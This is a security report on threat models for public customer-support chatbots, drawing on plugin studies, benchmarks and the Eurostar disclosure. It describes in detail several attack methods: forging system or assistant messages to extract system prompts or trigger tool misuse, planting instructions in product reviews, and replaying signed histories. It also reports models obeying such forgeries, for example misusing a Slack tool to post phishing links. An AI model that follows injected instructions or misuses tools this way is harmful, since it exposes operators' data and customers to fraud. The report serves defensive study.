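# Public customer support assistants: threat model and access scoping

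## What a public support assistant is and who can attack it

A public support assistant is a language model that a company has connected to its own documents, and often to its order and account systems, so that customers can ask it questions in a chat window, by email or over the phone. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one at a furniture retailer. It answers questions about opening hours, dimensions and assembly, and it can also file a return, schedule an installation or cancel an order for the customer. Customers could do all of this by hand on the website. The security problem arises because the company gives the assistant access to material that the public cannot open and also lets the public talk to it.

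### From question to answer

Suppose a visitor to the retailer's site types, "The sofa I ordered in March has a torn seam. Can I still return it?" The browser sends this message to a server. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins (ready-made add-ons that put a chatbot on a website). It found that plugins written for the WordPress publishing system pass the message from the website's own server straight to the company that runs the model. Commercial plugins that work on any site send it to the plugin maker's server first, so one more company handles the conversation.

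A model keeps no memory between messages, so the software around it has to supply the earlier conversation each time. Some plugins store that history on a server or with the model provider. Eight of the 17 leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new message. Visitors can edit whatever their browsers send, so on those eight plugins the untrusted text includes the assistant's supposed earlier answers as well as the new question.

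The software then finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company has prepared for this by cutting its documents into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs and converting each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts of similar meaning get similar numbers. The software converts the visitor's question in the same way and picks the k chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) writes this as R(q, D) → D_q = {d₁, …, d_k}, where q is the question, D the knowledge base and R the retriever. The generator G, the language model, then produces the answer y = G(q′) from the enlarged question q′ = (q, D_q), and in this notation neither R nor G takes the visitor's identity as an input.

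For the torn sofa, the search might return the returns policy, a clause of the guarantee and an old support ticket about the same seam. Untrusted text can also enter through this search if the knowledge base includes product reviews, customer tickets or pages copied from the web, because outsiders wrote some of that text. Fifteen of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied can automatically collect text from a website, and those plugins do not separate the shop's own product descriptions from the reviews underneath them.

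The server now assembles the prompt by joining the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the visitor normally never sees), the history, the retrieved chunks and the new question into one text. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this step. The model processes the whole text as a single stream of tokens (word fragments) and has no mechanism for telling trusted instructions from untrusted content. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a visitor's message or a retrieved page, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions that conflict with the system prompt but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

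To answer the question about the return, the assistant needs the date of the order. The model writes a request to a tool, in this case an order lookup with an order number filled in. An ordinary program runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt, and the model runs again. Order records contain text that customers typed, such as delivery notes, so they are another entry point for attackers. Finally, the server returns the answer and the browser displays it. If the chat window loads images from addresses in the answer, a manipulated answer can include a customer's data in an image address, and the browser will send that data to whoever runs the server at that address.

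### Three kinds of knowledge

The material a support assistant draws on differs in who may see it. Published documentation and terms, such as manuals, price lists and the returns policy, are already public, so the main risk is a wrong answer. Internal documents, such as troubleshooting procedures or notes on when a manager may waive a fee, are for staff. Records about a particular customer are for staff and that customer, so showing an order to anyone else is a data breach.

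The operator wants the assistant to apply rules from internal documents, such as when to waive a fee, without disclosing the rules themselves. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "protected knowledge" as stored content that the assistant may use to support an answer but must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy allows. It is doubtful that such a policy can hold against a patient questioner, since every answer that depends on a rule reveals a little of it. In an attack called knowledge extraction, the questioner collects these answers to copy the private knowledge base.

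Old support tickets fall into more than one category. A ticket explaining how a technician repaired a torn seam can help the next customer with the same problem, but it also holds the previous customer's name and address. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, which applies a seven-layer threat analysis method to a software company's support assistant, lists the threat that a new question will retrieve an old ticket from the company's indexed history and the answer will reveal another customer's details. The search makes this more likely, because a ticket about the identical fault may well be the closest match in the knowledge base. A company can also erase a customer from its main database at the customer's request and still have the same details in the search index.

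### Injection, identity and the confused deputy

In *direct prompt injection*, a visitor's own message makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. For example, a visitor claims to be a store manager running a test and asks for the staff discount code, and the model prints it even though the system prompt forbids giving it out.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads. For example, someone ends a sofa review with a sentence telling any AI system to recommend a rival shop. When another visitor later asks about that sofa, the search returns the review and the assistant recommends the rival.

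Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately use one name for direct and indirect attacks, which makes sense for a designer whose model must withstand either. The distinction still matters for a public assistant because the victims differ. In a direct attack, the attacker takes part in the conversation and the victim is usually the company. In an indirect attack, the attacker may never use the chat, and one planted text reaches every visitor whose question retrieves it. Neither attack needs a request that would look harmful elsewhere. This separates them from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules. A polite request for a discount code breaks none of those rules.

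A *service identity* is the account the assistant uses to read data and call tools, whoever is chatting. The retailer's assistant looks up orders through one account that can read every order. The order database logs the same account name whether the visitor is the buyer, a stranger or a script.

A *confused deputy* is a program with broad permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a visitor types in a neighbour's order number without having the right to see that order. The assistant's account has permission to read all orders, so the lookup succeeds and the neighbour's address appears in the chat.

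That last example contains no injection. The visitor asked a plain question and the assistant answered it, as the company built it to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues attribute attacks on other people's orders to poor implementation, and they are right that ordinary software can prevent such attacks. Injection increases the risk when the only barrier is a line in the system prompt such as "discuss an order only with its owner".

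In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, without that separation, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a comparable fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to judge how bad an injection could be by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools.

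### Who attacks, for what, and how

The table sets out what a company has to lose through a public assistant. Its rows overlap, since one conversation can serve several ends.

| Worth protecting | Who attacks | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential documents | Competitor, curious visitor | Long series of ordinary questions; direct injection that asks for the retrieved text or the system prompt |
| Customer records | Fraudster | Another customer's order number or email address; old tickets in the knowledge base; a lookup tool running under a wide service identity |
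| Accounts and money | Fraudster | Persuading the model to grant a refund, discount or free rebooking; tools that change contact details or reset passwords |
| Correct answers | Competitor or other person able to post content the assistant reads; curious visitor | Reviews, tickets or web pages carrying false claims or hidden instructions; coaxing out an embarrassing reply for a screenshot |
| Staff sessions | Fraudster | Text typed into the chat that does its damage when an employee opens the conversation in a logged-in browser |
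| Running costs | Competitor, anyone with a script | Floods of long questions, each of which the company pays a model provider to process |

The curious visitor is the least dangerous of these people and probably the most common. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are concerned enough about embarrassing screenshots to call keeping the assistant on the subject of furniture the largest problem in their retail example. That ranking assumes that the knowledge base contains no reviews and that, as they expect, a competent implementation stops one customer from acting on another's orders. If either assumption is wrong, the screenshot ranks lower.

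*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measured how often a fraudster can obtain a concession with a single message. Zhang wrote 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service and sent them to five models. Two language models then scored each first reply from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a success for the attacker. About 56% of attacks succeeded at the airline desk and about 28% at the hotel front desk. The success rate was roughly 13% to 17% at the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and in the low single digits at the health portal and the second-hand marketplace. After adjustment for the mix of scenarios, 26.5% of attacks succeeded against DeepSeek v3.2 and 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1. The most successful technique was to split a request into harmless-looking parts and have the model put them together.

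Zhang's agents had no tools or retrieval, so these numbers measure only what the agents said. A "success" is a reply that agrees to an unauthorised refund, and no money moves. An average of ten scripts per scenario is also weak support for a ranking of industries, and both judges (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1) graded their own replies as well as other models'. The models date from 2024 and 2025. The spread between settings holds up despite these limitations. The same kind of pressure works several times as often in one setting as in another, so a company learns little about its own assistant from a general average.

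A refund tool turns such a reply into a payment. Misuse of an account recovery tool can do even more harm, because a customer can lose the whole account, as in the case of Meta's account recovery assistant, which involved 20,225 Instagram accounts. A small request can also hide a larger one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a diner who books a table for six and, under "dietary preferences", asks for every allergy that earlier customers recorded.

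Running costs are a security concern alongside stolen records, because an assistant can stop working when its usage quota runs out. When Kaya and colleagues spot-checked chatbot websites in September 2024, they found 13 whose chatbots had stopped answering because the site's OpenAI quota had run out. Nobody showed that an attacker had used up these quotas, but an attacker could do so with a script.

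### What the formal threat models cover

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers of RAG systems by whether they can only ask questions and read answers ("black-box") or can inspect the system's internals ("white-box"), and by whether they already know part of the underlying data. This yields four types, from the "unaware observer", who has neither advantage, to the "aware insider", who has both. It is too optimistic to treat an anonymous visitor to a customer support assistant as an unaware observer, the weakest type. The company has published a good part of its knowledge base as help pages and terms, so any visitor can read some of the documents in advance and use them to judge what else the assistant is drawing on. A former employee knows even more about the underlying data.

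They then define three attacks. In *membership inference*, a challenger flips a coin to decide whether to include a document d* in the knowledge base. The attacker asks a question, sees the answer and guesses whether d* is there. The system is private if no attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time. For a retailer, d* might be a complaint filed by a named person, and confirming that it exists already reveals private information. *Leakage* occurs when an item from the sensitive part of the knowledge base appears word for word in the answer or, in a looser version, when the answer's similarity to a retrieved document passes a threshold. *Poisoning* adds planted documents to the knowledge base and counts as successful once the search returns one of them for the intended question. This is a weak test of success, because the model may still ignore the planted document.

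Ahmed and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a public chatbot through the same interface as everyone else. He cannot see the model's weights and does not know the system prompt, though probing may reveal it. He can write to the knowledge base through legitimate channels such as reviews and support tickets. They also assume that he can ask unlimited questions and automate them.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 135 works and found that research on this kind of patient attacker covers attacks far more than defences. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 31 study attacks with a broad aim, such as recovering as much unknown content as possible through repeated questions or steering answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Only 2 of the 56 papers mainly about defences address such broad attacks. The survey leaves out attacks that stay within the visitor's prompt and never exploit the external knowledge,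 so it complements Zhang's measurements.

The definitions of Arzanipour and colleagues have two gaps when applied to customer support. First, the output y is a piece of text, so the definitions don't cover actions such as cancelling an order or changing a password. Second, the sensitive set S is the same for every visitor. Showing an order is a breach only if the visitor isn't the customer who placed it, so a usable definition would need a separate set S(v) for each visitor v. The company can work out S(v) only if it knows who v is.

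### Employees, strangers and free retries

An assistant that a company gives its own staff differs from a public one because its users are identifiable. Employees log in, so the company can trace each question to a person, and anyone who tries to extract salary data risks losing their job. The assistant can also work with the employee's own permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email and calendar assistant whose user has nothing to gain from direct injection, because a successful attack would yield only what the user could already open. The danger there comes from third parties who send the user emails with hidden instructions. If someone plants malicious text in an internal manual, the company can probably find out who did it.

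Some companies give their employee assistant a service identity that reads every file, which loses much of this advantage. Employees still face the threat of dismissal, but visitors to a public website do not. They are anonymous, and if the company blocks one session or network address, the same person will often return under another a minute later. The assistant in MAESTRO's example falls between these cases because its customers log in, so the company can at least close an account. Even so, MAESTRO ranks the malicious customer as one of two high-priority actors.

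Anonymous attackers can retry without penalty, so even an attack that rarely works can become likely to succeed eventually. If each attempt to get some forbidden result succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1%, a company that tested each attack once would record 99% resistance, but an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once. A determined person can send 300 messages in a day or two, and a script can send them much faster.

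Measured attack success rates also rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives later figures, including some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reported tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. None of these tests involved a support assistant. The prediction column applies the formula to the single-try rate.

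| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

The likeliest reason for the gap is that targets are unequal. Take ten forbidden results, nine of which the model never gives up and one of which it gives up on 10% of tries. The average is 1% per try, just as before, but after 300 tries the attacker has almost certainly got that one and still has none of the other nine. Average success is 10%, a long way from 95%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, work this out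 for jailbreaks. They let the chance per try vary from target to target according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters α and β, and derive for large N:

success within N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The share of targets that have withstood every try shrinks as a power of N, rather than exponentially as in the simple formula. For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 39.6, the average success rate is again 1% per try, and the exact version of their result gives a success rate of about 58% within 300 tries. They estimated the parameters from 100 tries per target and predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method.

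The slower curve offers a company only limited reassurance, because it is an average over targets and an attacker can choose the easiest ones. Both formulas also assume that an attacker doesn't improve between attempts, but a person who reads each refusal and rewords the next message may do better over time. The success rate on a single attempt also isn't enough to tell which attack is worse. In tests against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method started with a lower success rate than another but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

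The chance that an attempt succeeds also depends heavily on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, which was often compromised in a graphical interface, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Models are also becoming more resistant to attack. Schneier gives a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on it failed in all 129 browser scenarios tested. If the simple formula held, 2.0% within 15 attempts would still mean a 95% chance of success after some 2,200 attempts, which a script could easily make. The less capable variants of GPT-5.6 did considerably worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts, and a company that pays for every customer message has a reason to consider smaller models.

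Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts to attack one assistant all failed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the chance of success per attempt below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the kinds of attack people tried. Willison also cautions that a more sophisticated attack might succeed, so he would not put a system into production where an injection could do irreversible damage. In a Gray Swan competition reported by Dziemian (2026), 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and attackers succeeded at least once against each model.

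David C passes on a design rule that avoids estimating p: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant serving an anonymous visitor could then reach the published help pages and very little else. This would make it less useful, since internal notes improve answers and customers want to hear about their own orders without waiting for a human. The alternative is to leave the material within the assistant's reach and rely on instructions, filters and the model's training to keep it from the wrong people. The incidents and experiments can therefore test whether a company should treat anything the assistant can reach on a visitor's behalf as available to that visitor.

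## Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites, and Eurostar's chatbot

A small company can set up a support assistant by installing a chatbot plugin and pointing it at the company's website. The plugin's maker decides what text the model receives and how the software labels that text. Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 plugins and measured the effects of two mistakes common among them: accepting a conversation history that visitors can edit, and mixing customers' reviews with the shop's own text. Developers train models to give priority to the system prompt, and both mistakes weaken that priority.

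### Finding and testing the plugins

The group searched the WordPress marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They kept the seven that ran in their test setup, had at least 50 installations and could answer from a site's own content. They also added ten commercial plugins that work on any website. Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code, so they searched for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2024 archive covered 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them contained one of the plugins. By April 2025 the number had risen to 17,474.

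These counts include every site with a plugin installed, whether or not its chatbot works. When the group visited 200 of the sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered, which suggests about 6,500 working chatbots in the August 2024 count. The study leaves out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya and colleagues consider less prone to these mistakes. Most of the sites are small, but some belong to local governments, universities and international airports.

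The group installed each plugin on a test site of their own and recorded what the browser sent with every message. They then built a simulation of the plugins' designs that let them change one thing at a time. They also ran two limited tests on live websites, where they questioned chatbots but posted nothing and changed no settings.

### Visitors who write both sides of the conversation

Software that calls a commercial model sends it a list of messages, each labeled with a role. The *system* role marks the operator's instructions, *user* marks what the visitor typed, *assistant* marks the model's earlier replies, and *tool* marks the results of searches and lookups. OpenAI and other developers train their models to follow an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages come first and tool results last. The training includes many examples of user messages that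 try to override a system message, and the model learns to refuse them.

The model learns to rank the labels, and it can't check who wrote the text under them. The protection therefore works only if the operator's software labels every message correctly.

The eight plugins that leave the history in the visitor's browser don't check that the returned history is genuine, so a visitor can invent an earlier reply in which the assistant agreed to something. On seven of the eight, the visitor can also add a message under the system role. The model then receives the visitor's instructions alongside the operator's and has no way to distinguish them.

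Kaya and colleagues point out that this attack changes as little as one token, from "user" to "system", but puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained on. In training, attempts to override the operator came under a low-ranking label, so an attempt under the operator's own label looks like an instruction to follow.

The eight plugins were on about 8,000 of the sites. A site owner would have trouble noticing the attack, because none of the eight showed forged messages in its dashboard. If a visitor replaced the chatbot's opening greeting, the log still showed the original.

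The group tested this on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, which the paper identifies only as P1. A plain request for the system prompt succeeded on 1% of the sites. Placing a forged system message before the request raised the success rate to 56%, and a forged assistant reply raised it to 55%. In all, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their system prompts to one method or the other.

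The researchers didn't have the real prompts, so they counted an answer as a success if at least three of its sentences read like operator instructions. A model can invent such text, but 31% of the extracted prompts exactly matched templates that P1's maker supplies to its customers, so at least those were real. The jump from 1% to 56% also overstates the effect of the forged role, because only the forged message was worded to persuade. The simulation gives a better comparison because it used the same attack instructions under each role.

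### Three attacks on eleven models

For the simulation, the group copied 35 product pages from a maker of water bottles and told the model that it was the company's sales agent. They then tried to make it do three things it shouldn't:

- reveal its system prompt;
- write a short computer program, as an example of work that a shop doesn't want to pay for;
- misuse a tool that posts notices to Slack, a workplace messaging service.

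The chatbot was supposed to use the Slack tool to alert one staff channel when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attack made it post a link the attacker chose in a channel the whole company reads, which is an easy way to start a phishing attack.

The group tested each attack against three system prompts. The first, a loose prompt, tells the model to answer from the supplied information but sets no strict limits on other tasks. It resembles a template found on 36% of the live chatbots whose prompts the group had extracted. The second, a hardened prompt, forbids anything outside the chatbot's role and resembles a template found on 33% of those chatbots. The third adds an explicit ban on programming.

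The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google. Their makers released them between May 2024 and mid-2025, so even the newest was more than a year old by October 2026. Each combination ran ten times. The table gives the average share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

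| Attack | System prompt | Sent as a visitor's message | Sent as a forged assistant reply | Sent as a forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened, programming banned | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write a program | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
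| Write a program | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Write a program | Hardened, programming banned | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | Hardened, programming banned | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The last column covers only OpenAI's models because the other two companies' models accept only one system message. Comparing the bottom three rows across columns is therefore misleading. On the five OpenAI models, the visitor's message led to misuse of the Slack tool in 2 of 150 runs, and the forged system message did so in 65 of 150.

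Kaya and colleagues summarise the effect of forged histories as a three- to eightfold increase in unintended behaviour. For unauthorised tasks such as programming, they give success rates of 25–100% when a plugin breaks the boundaries between roles and 0–25% when it keeps them. Those ranges fit the results for forged system messages, but forged assistant replies succeeded only 15% of the time against a prompt that named the forbidden task. The effect is also hard to express as a single multiple, because in some settings an attack in the visitor's own message never worked, while for tool misuse the average success rate across all eleven models rose only from 37% to 62% when the attack came as a forged assistant reply.

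The label had the clearest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, which followed instructions to misuse the tool in none of 30 runs when they came from the visitor, but in all 30 when they appeared as one of its own earlier replies. Forgery was unnecessary with the three Gemini models, which misused the tool in all 90 runs in which a visitor simply typed the instructions.

These attacks were fairly basic. The group wrote five versions of each and kept the one that worked best on a few of the models, so a determined attacker might do better. Newer models are better at refusing instructions from visitors and web pages, but this probably doesn't help much against a forged system message, since a model that follows its operator more closely may also be more likely to follow a message forged in the operator's name.

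### Reviews that reach the model as instructions

The group sampled 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots to find out how often customers' reviews end up in a chatbot's knowledge base. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 showed these on their product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, such as why a named customer was unhappy with a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

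All 100 shops used the same plugin, P1, so the 13% may not hold for other plugins. It is probably too low for P1 itself, because the group asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss individual customers.

Under the instruction hierarchy, retrieved text belongs in the tool role, where the model gives it the least authority. Only one of the fifteen plugins that collect website text puts it there. Seven put it in the system role, so on those sites a stranger's review has the same authority as the shop's own rules.

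Kaya and colleagues simulated an attack in which a competitor planted a review of a water bottle containing an instruction to search the web for a rival brand. The attack succeeded if a customer who asked about the bottle got links for the rival. When the software put the retrieved text in the tool role, the attack succeeded in 6–13% of runs, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the start and end of the retrieved text. When the software added the text to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins do, the attack succeeded in 28–41% of runs.

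Results differed sharply between models, which the averages don't show. With the review at the end of the system prompt, the attack never worked on six of the eleven models. It worked in most runs on o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and less often on GPT-4.1. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to advanced models being better at following instructions in a system prompt. All five vulnerable models came out in 2025, while the attack never worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest older models tested. A shop that upgrades its model but keeps such a plugin could therefore end up less safe.

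A planted review keeps working until someone removes it, and it is hard to find because only two of the fifteen plugins show in their dashboards which passages the software retrieved. On the others, the owner sees only an ordinary question followed by a strange answer.

### What hardened prompts stopped

Against visitors who only typed messages, the hardened prompt worked well on two of the three attacks, cutting the success rate from 28% to zero for revealing the system prompt and from 10% to zero for writing a program. Against forged histories, it reduced program writing by a third or more but made no clear difference to how often a forged message extracted the system prompt. The explicit ban on programming reduced program writing further, so such bans are useful if a company can list in advance what it doesn't want the chatbot to do.

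Hardening the system prompt did not reduce tool misuse. The visitor's message succeeded in 37% of runs with the loose prompt and in 37–38% with the hardened ones. With forged histories, hardening raised the rate, mainly because a few models went from rarely misusing the tool to nearly always doing so. GPT-4o, for instance, ignored the forged system message in all ten runs with the loose prompt and obeyed it in all ten with each of the hardened prompts. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the system prompt is largely separate from that of the tool's instructions. The hardened prompts limit the chatbot's subjects and tasks, but the attack tried to replace the Slack tool's instructions, which are a separate passage.

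This gap matters more as chatbots gain tools. P1 introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers could see 144 P1 chatbots with them enabled. Site developers had added their own tools to 42 of these. The researchers didn't test these custom tools because doing so might have changed real records, but leaked descriptions suggest that some look up orders, recover passwords or send emails.

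Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti tested email tools on live support chatbots. He earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws in customer service chatbots. Some chatbots will email a visitor a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on an email so that the chatbot took him for a genuine customer. The forged email and an instruction typed into the chat together made the chatbot send what was in effect a phishing email from the company's own support address.

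The Santa Barbara group built two defences. One, called UGCBuster, keeps customers' text out of the knowledge base. Reviews and comments usually sit in their own sections of a page's code, so a language model checks each section for signs of customer text, such as usernames and timestamps. The developer can exclude the sections it flags. On 30 pages from ten shops, UGCBuster found the right sections with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

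In the other defence, a language model rewrites the tool's instructions to include rules such as using only the preset channel and topics, which reduced successful attacks by 40–75%. Applied to the 37% success rate for a visitor's typed message, that reduction would leave between 9% and 22%, which would not stop an attacker who can try again. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that neither defence had been tested against attackers who knew about it and adapted.

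Plugins can guard against forged histories more dependably without relying on the model. They can keep the conversation on the server, where visitors can't edit it. Or they can digitally sign each genuine message with a key that only the server holds, and reject any message whose signature doesn't match.

### Plugins that exposed documents directly

Some of the plugins leaked information without any attack on the model. Four sent the operator's system prompt to the browser in plain text. Another contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site's OpenAI API key. Anyone could have used that key to run up charges on the site's account. Kaya and colleagues also found live chatbots that disclosed email addresses and past exchanges with customers, because none of the plugins helps site owners remove personal details from the material they supply.

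*Wild Chatbots*, an earlier poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues from the same group, reports a more serious problem for companies that have uploaded internal files. In July 2024, they searched a smaller part of the web and found 3,094 sites with one of 20 plugins. Three of those plugins, used by more than 250 university websites, exposed the documents that administrators had uploaded, word for word. The documents contained possibly non-public information such as email addresses.

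The poster doesn't name the three plugins or explain how the documents were exposed, and the later paper doesn't include exposed documents in its list of additional weaknesses. The only source for this finding is therefore one sentence in the poster. If it is correct, anyone who knew where to look could have copied the full documents without the repeated questioning that knowledge extraction requires.

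### How the plugin makers responded

The group told the makers of all eight vulnerable plugins about forged histories in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, P1's maker had moved the conversation history to the server and issued stricter system prompts that forbid programming. The maker of P2, the most popular WordPress plugin in the study, acknowledged the problem but said some customers' setups depend on modifying messages. P2 now records a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message.

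The other six either didn't reply or didn't act on the flaw. In the April 2025 count, the seven plugins without a fix were on about 5,700 sites. The researchers also warned the makers of P1 and P2 about text from reviews, but neither acted.

### Eurostar checked only the last message

Companies that run their own chatbots can make the same mistake. In 2025, Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found that the chatbot on the train operator Eurostar's website also accepted forged histories, even though Eurostar had built a defence that should have prevented this.

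*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's account. The browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every message. A filter examined each new message, and the server signed it if it passed. But on each turn the server checked only the latest message's signature, so Donald could send a harmless new message and rewrite the earlier ones. The model read the entire conversation, including the rewritten messages, which the filter had not examined.

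Kaya and colleagues recommend signing each message so that forgeries fail. Eurostar's chatbot had a similar safeguard but didn't check all of the signatures.

Donald used the gap to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The prompt included an instruction to format answers in HTML, the language of web pages, and the chat window displayed them without removing anything dangerous, so he could make the chatbot produce code that ran in his own browser. He also found that the server accepted invented identifiers for conversations and messages, such as a simple word instead of a long random string.

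The chatbot could expose little else. Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that all customer data was behind a login. Donald also wrote that prompt injection had not exposed other users' data.

Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar about the flaws on 11 June 2025 and got no answer, even after a reminder a week later. After nearly a month, the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its process for receiving such reports and had no record of the original email. At one point it suggested the researchers were attempting blackmail. Pen Test Partners published its findings in December.

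Accounts differ on whether Eurostar fixed all the flaws. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before it published, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports only that Eurostar addressed some of the flaws.

### How serious the Eurostar flaws were

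Donald argued that the greater risk would come later, when Eurostar let the chatbot handle personal data or account details. He also described how the flaws might already have harmed other people. An attacker could plant code in a conversation, and the weak checks on identifiers could then cause the server to replay that conversation in someone else's chat window.

Critics replied in print that most of this wasn't a vulnerability. On their definition, a vulnerability lets an attacker cross a security boundary, such as by reading another customer's data, taking an action without permission or running code in another person's browser. Donald had shown none of these. Getting past the filter of a chatbot that knows only public information only changes the text it returns. A system prompt needn't be secret either, and Anthropic publishes those of its own consumer apps. Code that runs only in the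 attacker's own browser, known as self-XSS, is a real bug, but companies that pay for reports of security flaws usually don't pay for it. Hackaday also notes that Donald himself was the only possible target of the chatbot's output.

The critics are right about the chatbot that Donald tested. The replay attack in particular remains a guess, because it depends on how Eurostar stored conversations and on whether an attacker could get another visitor to load a chosen one. Donald had a good reason not to test it, since that would have meant interfering with other people's conversations. The code could also have done more damage if employees had opened the chats in their own logged-in browsers, but nobody has shown that they did.

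The critics' argument is not a good reason to leave such flaws unfixed. Customers were safe because Eurostar hadn't connected the chatbot to their records, and the filter did nothing to protect them. If Eurostar had added a booking tool before it repaired the signature check, an attacker could have used a forged history to reach that tool as well. The Slack experiment shows how easily an attacker could get the models of that time to misuse a tool once a forged history was in place. P2 already accepts forged system messages and lets site owners connect their own tools, including ones that run code on the server. About 3,400 websites had P2 installed in April 2025.

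## Air Canada's chatbot and wrong answers about terms

A chatbot that knows only public information can still cost its operator money if a customer relies on a wrong answer. The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A customer asked the chatbot a plain question about a fare and believed the reply, with no attack on the chatbot involved.

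### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests once the trip was over.

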